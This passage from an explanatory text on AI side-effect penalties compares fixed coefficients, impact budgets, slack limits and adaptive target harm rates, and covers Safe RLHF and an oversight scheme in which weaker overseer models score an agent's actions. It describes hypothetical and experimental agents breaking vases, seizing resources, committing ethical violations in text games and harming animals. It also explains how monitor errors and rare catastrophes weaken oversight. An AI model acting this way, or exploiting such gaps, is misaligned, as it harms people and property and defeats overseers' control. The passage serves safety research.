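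Both figures are above 40, so the acceptance rule predicts that the system trained at λ = 0.05 would reject these trades, as it did. It would accept them only if λ were below about 0.02 in the first case and 0.035 in the second. These thresholds are rough, since the results varied between training runs and Yuan tried no value between 0 and 0.05.

The total penalty also grows with trial size, while the reward for a correct selection stays at 1 point. The simulated trials had 4 to 10 dose levels and up to six patients per level. If a quarter of patients had a toxic event, the penalty would be 0.3 points in a trial with 24 patients and 0.75 in one with 60. Yuan found that the penalized system became more conservative relative to standard designs as the number of doses grew.

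Systems with the same λ can also balance toxic events against correct selections differently, depending on how they were trained. With λ still at 0.05, using larger batches of simulated trials for each update reduced toxic events from 6.63 to 5.80 and correct selections from 56.3 to 55.1 percent.

Standard trial designs did better than this system at some prices. The continual reassessment method, an established statistical design, chose the correct dose in 59.6 percent of trials with 8.39 toxic events. That is slightly more accurate than the unpenalized system at the first learning rate, with 1.38 fewer toxic events per trial. At λ = 0 the system was therefore not paying toxicity for the greatest available accuracy. (The comparison is a little uneven, since Yuan simulated each standard design once.)

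The coefficient here has a meaning that a coefficient on general impact lacks, because a doctor can say what a toxic event is. Choosing its value is still hard, because the toxic events happen to patients in the trial, while the benefit of a correct dose goes mostly to later patients. Setting a reward of 0.05 per event means deciding how to weigh one group against the other. Yuan recommends calibrating the penalty against an explicit criterion for safety or usefulness, instead of picking the value that gives the highest total reward.

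## Can a budget, a permitted loss of reward or a target rate replace the coefficient?

Yuan advised calibrating the penalty against an explicit criterion. A trial designer might allow an average of seven toxic events per trial, then search for the λ that keeps the system at that average. The designer does not have to state how many toxic events a correct dose is worth. Similarly, the designer of the box-carrying robot could set a budget that limits the robot's total impact, a slack that limits how much task reward it may lose to avoid side effects, or a target rate that fixes how often it may do damage.

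### A cap on total impact

An agent with an impact budget *B* takes the plan with the most task reward among those whose measured impact is no larger than *B*:

$$\max_{\text{plans}}\; u(\text{plan}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(\text{plan}) \le B$$

In the living room, the detour has an impact of 1 and the route through the vase has an impact of 5. The robot stays put if its budget is below 1, takes the detour if its budget is at least 1 but below 5, and breaks the vase if its budget is 5 or more.

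Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* for caps over fixed coefficients wherever a requirement is non-negotiable. A cap has the same units as the quantity it limits, so the designer can state it in advance and check it afterwards. A coefficient sets only a trade-off, so the designer has to train a system to find out what level it produces. In an example they reproduce, the aim was to remove at least half of a neural network's connections, and a search over fixed coefficients took seven full training runs to get within one percentage point of that target.

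A cap also avoids the problem of the rescaled reward. If the designer multiplies the task reward by 10, the same plans stay within the budget and the same one is best. Relaxing a cap is also easier to notice. Raising the robot's budget from 1 to 5 and lowering λ from 0.6 to 0.4 both send it through the vase, but the first openly changes the specification, while Ramirez and colleagues warn that changes like the second can pass for routine tuning.

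The argument of Ramirez and colleagues is strongest when designers already know the limit. A program for a phone has to fit in the phone's memory, which has a fixed size. Designers have no comparable fact for deciding how much relative reachability a cleaning robot may destroy. Ramirez and colleagues also leave soft preferences out of their argument, and side effects are often a matter of preference.

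### The price that a budget implies

The *Lagrange multiplier* connects a cap to a price. Suppose we let the agent exceed the budget, but subtract λ points for each unit by which it does so, and credit λ points for each unit it leaves unused. Its score is then

$$u - \lambda\,(I - B) = u - \lambda I + \lambda B$$

The last term is the same for every plan, so the agent ranks plans by *u* − λ*I*, the usual penalised reward. The multiplier is the value of λ at which the agent chooses an impact of exactly *B*, even though it is free to exceed *B*.

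Suppose a cleaning robot that causes *I* units of impact earns 10√*I* points, so that each further unit earns less than the one before. At an impact of *I*, the reward rises at 5/√*I* points per unit. With a budget of 4, the robot earns 20 points, and the reward is rising at 2.5 points per unit. A robot with no budget and λ = 2.5 would also stop at 4, because the reward rises faster than 2.5 points per unit before that level and more slowly after it. The table shows other budgets, and a second job in which the same impact earns a fifth as much.

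| Job | Budget | Task reward | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 10√*I* | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Earns 10√*I* | 4 | 20 | 2.5 |
| Earns 10√*I* | 25 | 50 | 1 |
| Earns 2√*I* | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |

A designer who gives both robots a budget of 4 stops the first from doing damage that would earn 2 points per unit, but lets the second do damage that earns only 0.6 per unit. This makes little sense if the two robots work in similar houses. Someone who thinks a unit of impact matters equally in both would want the same λ for both robots and a different budget for each. A fixed budget suits a designer who cares about the total, for instance because a river can absorb only so much waste.

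### When no multiplier reproduces the cap

Ramirez and colleagues prove that the right coefficient gives the same answer as the cap when the problem is *convex*. Roughly, this means that each further unit of impact brings a smaller gain in reward, as it does for the cleaning robot. The paperclip factory in case 1 does not meet this condition. A cap of 6 selects normal running there, but no value of λ does.

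Their own example shows the same failure with a continuous range of options. The designer chooses an angle *x* between 0 and 90 degrees to make cos *x* as small as possible while keeping sin *x* at or below a cap. With a cap of 0.6, the best angle is about 37 degrees, where cos *x* is 0.8. If the designer instead drops the cap and minimizes cos *x* + *c* sin *x*, where *c* is a coefficient, the best angle is 90 degrees for every *c* below 1 and 0 degrees for every *c* above 1. At 90 degrees sin *x* is 1, which violates the cap, and at 0 degrees there is no progress on the objective. Setting *c* to 0.75, the Lagrange multiplier for this cap, does not help. The sum is then 1.25 at 37 degrees, 1 at 0 degrees and 0.75 at 90 degrees, so the angle that is best under the cap becomes the worst choice.

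A designer can restore the multiplier by capping *average* impact, but this reintroduces the gamble from the factory example. Suppose the average impact in case 1 must not exceed 6. The agent can then seize the region's steel with a probability of 75 percent and otherwise do nothing. Its average impact is 0.75 × 8 = 6, exactly the cap, and its average reward is 0.75, against 0.4 for normal running. The implied λ is 0.125, the value at which seizing the steel and doing nothing score equally. To rule out the gamble, the designer has to cap the impact of every run.

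### A ban as a price

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a method that Sootla and colleagues proposed in 2022 for imposing such a cap. The agent tracks how much of its budget remains. It receives the full task reward until it overspends, and then a reward of minus infinity. Impact therefore has a price of zero until the budget runs out, and any further impact has an infinite price.

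The price of zero causes trouble whenever the budget is larger than the job needs. Suppose the box-carrying robot moves up to ten boxes a day, each with an impact of 1, so its designer gives it a daily budget of 10 to allow for the busiest days. Breaking the vase adds 4 units. On a day with ten boxes, the robot has no budget left for breaking the vase, so it goes around. On a day with six boxes, it has 4 units left, so it breaks the vase to save a few steps.

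An infinite penalty for exceeding the cap causes trouble as soon as anything is uncertain. Suppose running the factory normally carries a one-in-a-million chance of a fire whose impact exceeds the cap. The expected penalty is still infinite, so the agent never runs the factory. An infinite weight rules out any chance of a breach, but *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) shows that above a certain finite weight, the best policy already keeps to a limit on the average impact or on the probability of a breach.

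Suppose the agent in the factory loses *F* points only when it exceeds a cap of 6. The catastrophe is then worth 1 − *F*, which is less than normal running as long as *F* is above about 0.6. Normal running is worth 0.4 − *F*/1,000,000, which is better than doing nothing as long as *F* is below 400,000. Any fine between these values gives the behaviour the designer wants, but the size of the fine still determines which risks the agent takes. With a fine of 100, the agent will accept a plan worth 0.4 points if the chance of exceeding the cap is below 0.4 percent, and with a fine of 10, if it is below 4 percent.

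### Learning the multiplier during training

A designer who knows the cap can leave the multiplier to an algorithm. In the method that Ramirez and colleagues use as their illustration, λ usually starts at zero and moves after each training step:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(I - B)\big)$$

The step size η sets how fast λ moves. λ rises when the system exceeds the cap, which puts more weight on reducing impact, and falls when the system is within the cap, which puts more weight on the task. Ramirez and colleagues tested this on a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 percent. The method reached 70 percent at step sizes that differed by orders of magnitude, while none of the fixed coefficients on the same grid of values did. A poor step size makes the search slower or less stable, but a poor coefficient changes the trade-off between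 task and impact that training optimizes.

Developers use this method to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's replies, and training moves the model towards the replies they prefer. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes a variant, Safe RLHF, that collects separate judgements of helpfulness and harm and trains a scoring model on each. Safe RLHF then maximizes the average helpfulness score while keeping the average harm score at or below a threshold *d*. The multiplier λ between the two scores changes throughout training.

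*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the method to models that handle images as well as text. Training alternates between updating the model and updating λ, which follows a running average of the harm scores. The helpfulness and harm terms are both divided by 1 + λ, so at λ = 1 each has half the weight, and at λ = 9 harm has nine tenths of the weight. The division keeps a large λ from producing very large updates and leaves the exchange rate between the two terms at λ.

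Nobody has to guess λ here, but the developers still choose the threshold *d*, and the raters' comparisons determine what the harm score measures. In some versions, the developers also choose a maximum for λ. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests its algorithm on the small language model Pythia-70m, restricts λ to a range from zero to a fixed maximum. If keeping harm below the threshold would take a higher λ, the model can go on exceeding the threshold. The maximum is therefore the most helpfulness that the developers will give up to reduce harm by one unit.

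The threshold also applies to an average. On an invented harm scale from 0 to 1, a model whose replies are all slightly improper, each scoring 0.1, meets a threshold of 0.1. So does a model that gives nine harmless replies for every one that scores 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) states that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets its threshold. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), later methods replace the limit on the average with a guarantee that holds with high probability, or with a condition on the whole distribution of harm scores. To choose between these, developers have to judge whether one very harmful reply is worse than ten slightly harmful ones.

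In some problems the learned multiplier never settles. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time watching each of two regions, and as much of the remaining time as possible at a base. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It can meet the requirement by choosing at random between its two options at every step.

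Suppose instead that the agent earns 1 point for each step at the base and *w* points for each step in either region. If *w* is below 1, it leaves each region at once and spends half its time at the base, so it spends at most a quarter in each region if it divides its visits equally. If *w* is above 1, it settles in one region and never visits the other. If *w* is exactly 1, every step earns 1 point, so the right behaviour scores the same as never moving. Giving the two regions different weights only makes it neglect one of them.

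Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the problem by letting the weights keep changing while the agent works. A region's weight rises when the agent has neglected that region and falls when the agent has watched it enough, so the agent moves back and forth. They prove that the agent meets the requirements in the long run and comes close to the best possible time at the base. This guarantee is lost if the updates ever stop, because no single set of weights produces the right behaviour.

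### A permitted loss of reward

With a budget, the agent maximizes task reward while keeping its impact within a fixed limit. Saisubramanian and colleagues instead limit the task reward that the agent may lose in order to reduce side effects, and this limit is the *slack*. The agent first works out the best reward it could earn on the task alone. Among the plans that come within the slack of that reward, it then takes the one with the smallest penalty for side effects.

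In the living room the best reward is 6, for the route through the vase, and the detour earns 4. With a slack below 2 the robot breaks the vase, and with a slack of at least 2 but less than 6 it goes around. At a slack of 6, staying put is also allowed, and since it has the least measured impact, the robot stays put and delivers nothing. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that a very high slack can have this effect.

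People can often say what slack they would accept, because it is in the units of the task, such as minutes. Saisubramanian and colleagues also give a procedure that calculates the smallest slack at which the agent can avoid side effects altogether:

1. Find the best reward for the task.
2. Remove every action that causes a side effect, and find the best reward again.
3. Subtract the second reward from the first.

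For the living room this gives a slack of 6 − 4 = 2. If a wall blocks the detour, every plan that completes the delivery breaks the vase, so the procedure returns an infinite slack and the user has to choose a number. The procedure also doesn't account for whether avoiding the side effects is worth the lost reward. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe an agent that can avoid all side effects by giving up half of its best possible reward, or can give up a quarter and cause side effects with a penalty of 3. They note that many people would not give up the second quarter to avoid 3 units of penalty, but an agent with the larger slack will.

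The exchange rate implied by a slack is the reward the agent gives up divided by the impact it avoids. The table gives this rate for a robot with a slack of 2 in four invented rooms. The straight route earns 6 points in each room.

| On the straight route | Reward lost by going around | Impact avoided | What the robot does | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vase | 2 | 4 | Goes around | At least 0.5 |
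| A rug it would scuff | 2 | 0.1 | Goes around | At least 20 |
| One vase, with a longer detour | 3 | 4 | Breaks the vase | At most 0.75 |
| Ten vases, with a longer detour | 3 | 40 | Breaks all ten | At most 0.075 |

No single λ fits all four rows. The robot gives up 2 points to save a rug from a scuff, but won't give up 3 to save ten vases. It will give up any amount of reward within the slack for even the smallest reduction in impact, but nothing beyond the slack, however much damage that would prevent. Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict their method to side effects that are undesirable but not critical for safety, and the last row shows why that restriction is needed.

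Designers often express slack as a percentage, which makes its size depend on where zero lies. When side effects were unavoidable, Saisubramanian and colleagues set the slack at 15 percent of the expected cost of the task, because the slacks they had calculated for avoidable side effects were typically within 15 percent. In the living room, the straight route earns 6 points, so a 15 percent slack is 0.9 points. That is too little for the detour, and the vase breaks. If the designer raises the delivery reward from 10 points to 100, the straight route earns 96 and the slack grows to 14.4. The robot will now walk up to 14 extra steps to spare the vase, although neither the vase nor the room has changed.

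A slack can be stricter than it looks, depending on how the agent applies it. The planning method that Saisubramanian and colleagues build on allows a loss of (1 − γ)δ at each decision, where δ is the slack and γ is the discount factor. The discounted allowances add up to δ, so the total loss can't exceed the slack. At the discount factor of 0.95 that they used, a slack of 2 points allows a loss of only 0.1 at any one decision. The agent therefore can't take a detour that loses most of the 2 points when it turns off the straight path, even if the detour's total loss is within the slack.

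Their experiments used two simulated worlds, one where an agent pushes a box across a floor with some surfaces it should avoid, and one where a car drives through puddles and can splash pedestrians. The researchers varied the slack from 40 to 100 percent of the calculated minimum. As the slack grew, the penalty for side effects tended to fall, while performance on the task changed only a little. Because the agents could avoid side effects with little loss of performance, the results don't show how people would set the slack if avoiding them required a large loss.

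Slack also doesn't determine how to weigh one side effect against another. In the driving world, splashing had a penalty of 10 when a pedestrian was near and 5 otherwise. Suppose the slack lets the car choose between two routes but not slow down on either. One route has three puddles with nobody near, and the other has one puddle with a pedestrian beside it. The penalties are 15 and 10, so the car splashes the pedestrian. A designer who dislikes this has to change the ratio of the penalties, because changing the slack would at best let the car avoid the choice.

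### A target rate of harm

Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (May 2026) adjusts λ during use to hold harm at a chosen rate. It replaces AUP's auxiliary goals with *overseers*, which can be weaker AI models or any other source of scores. At each step, the main agent scores the available actions for usefulness, and every overseer scores them too. The penalty for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for that action and their scores for a cautious fallback action. The agent takes the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the penalty.

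It then observes a loss between 0 and 1, where 1 might mean that the action did harm and 0 that it did none, and updates λ:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\text{loss}_t - \alpha)$$

The designer chooses α, the target rate. Suppose α is 0.1 and the step size η is 0.1. λ then rises by 0.09 after a harmful action and falls by 0.01 after a harmless one. Nine harmless actions cancel one harmful action, so λ holds steady when one action in ten does harm. The same rule adjusts the multiplier in training, with a cap in place of the target rate. Here, however, the updates continue after deployment and respond to whatever the agent encounters. The penalty has no SCALE either, because the updates would compensate for any change of units.

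The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Every change in λ is η times the difference between a loss and α, so the total loss in excess of the target equals the total change in λ divided by η. Overman and Bayati show that λ can't grow without limit. Above some value, which they write λ̄, the penalty outweighs any gain in usefulness and the agent always takes the fallback action. The fallback does no harm, so from there λ can only fall. Over the first *T* steps, starting from λ₀, they therefore have

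$$\text{average loss} \;\le\; \alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{T}$$

If λ starts at 0, λ̄ is 2 and η is 0.1, the agent can take at most 21 more harmful actions than the target allows, however long it runs. With a target of 10 percent, the bound on the rate of harmful actions is 31 percent after 100 steps, 12.1 percent after 1,000 and 10.2 percent after 10,000. These bounds hold for any sequence of situations, including one an adversary picks.

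The proof needs a fallback action that never does harm. A car on a winding road has no such action, since doing nothing would crash it. The overseers must also score every other action at least slightly differently from the fallback, because λ can't discourage an action whose penalty is zero. If the differences are small, the guarantee takes longer to have an effect. Suppose a harmful action can be up to 10 points more useful than the fallback. If the overseers' total scores for harmful actions always differ from the fallback's by at least 2, a λ of 5 prevents all harm. If the minimum difference is only 0.1, preventing all harm takes a λ of 100, and with the same step size the agent could do about 1,000 harmful actions beyond its target before λ reached that value.

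Someone also has to observe the losses. Overman and Bayati show that delays and random errors weaken the bound only to a limited extent, but a consistent error makes the true rate differ from the recorded one. If a monitor misses a third of the harmful actions, a recorded rate of 10 percent means a true rate of 15 percent.

Overman and Bayati state that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and the update rule shows why. An agent that causes one disaster in 10,000 steps has a loss rate of 0.01 percent, far below any likely target, so λ keeps drifting down. At α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, every hundred harmless steps lower λ by 1, so a long quiet period leaves the agent less cautious just before the disaster. The disaster then raises λ by only 0.09. Overman and Bayati recommend also monitoring individual actions for such risks.

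### Two text games and a changing season

Overman and Bayati tested the method on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of interactive stories in which the player can often gain by lying, stealing or hurting someone. At each step, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the roughly five available actions by how much they would help in the game. Five overseers, all running on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, scored them for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The fallback was the action with the fewest ethical violations. The loss counted only violations beyond that minimum, so the agent was not penalized for violations it could not avoid. Each result averages ten runs of 100 steps.

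| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The rates came close to their targets in both games. They ended slightly high at 5 percent, which Overman and Bayati attribute to the short runs. The check is not fully independent, because Sonnet 4.5 also counted the violations, though in separate calls. The results therefore show that the method controls the rate of violations that this model recognizes.

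The same target had very different effects on reward. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, an agent with a target of 15 percent earned as much as one with no penalty. In *Pendragon Rising*, it earned 92 points less and committed 18 fewer violations per 100 steps, losing about 5 points for each violation avoided. These figures are rough because rewards varied a lot between runs. A designer who sets 15 percent for both games gives up about a fifth of the reward in *Pendragon Rising* and none in *Hero of Kendrickstone*. If a violation matters equally in both games, it would be better to fix how much reward the agent should give up to avoid one than to fix the violation rate.

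Overman and Bayati also compared the method with a fixed λ. In their experiment, an agent crosses a grid of 120 cells towards a goal and harms any animals in the cells it enters. Eight species live on the grid, and they are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. The penalty follows the original AUP design, with one auxiliary goal for each species, and the loss is 1 for any step that harms at least one animal. One agent had λ fixed at 0.2, and the other adjusted λ towards a target rate of 22.5 percent. The two did harm at almost the same rate, on 22.5 and 22.9 percent of steps, but the adjusting agent earned a reward of 70, against 62 for the fixed one. Its rate of harm also varied much less between runs.

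To show where the difference comes from, they ran both agents for 70 steps in the same summer grid and the same winter grid.

| Season | Agent | Animals harmed | Longest wait, in steps | Cells visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Fixed λ | 88 | 24 | 34 |
| Summer | Target rate | 61 | 14 | 24 |
| Winter | Fixed λ | 19 | 33 | 19 |
| Winter | Target rate | 55 | 12 | 36 |

The adjusting agent harmed fewer animals in summer than the agent with the fixed λ, but almost three times as many in winter. Overman and Bayati call the extra winter harm the correct trade-off, because each cell then holds fewer animals and exploring more earns much more reward. But if every animal counts equally, the adjusting agent did worse overall, harming 116 animals to the other agent's 107. These are single short runs, so the totals may not be typical, but neither the adjusting agent's loss nor its target depended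 on how many animals it harmed in total. Its loss was 1 whether a step harmed one animal or ten, and its target limited the number of harmful steps.

A designer could make the loss proportional to the number of animals, for example 0.1 for each animal up to a maximum of 1. The agent would then have to use its allowance on steps that harm few animals, and the same target of 22.5 percent would permit a different amount of damage. Choosing between these loss functions means deciding whether harming ten animals at once is worse than harming one. The experiment also gives no reason to think that harm on 22.5 percent of steps is acceptable, since Overman and Bayati chose that comparison because the two agents' rates matched.
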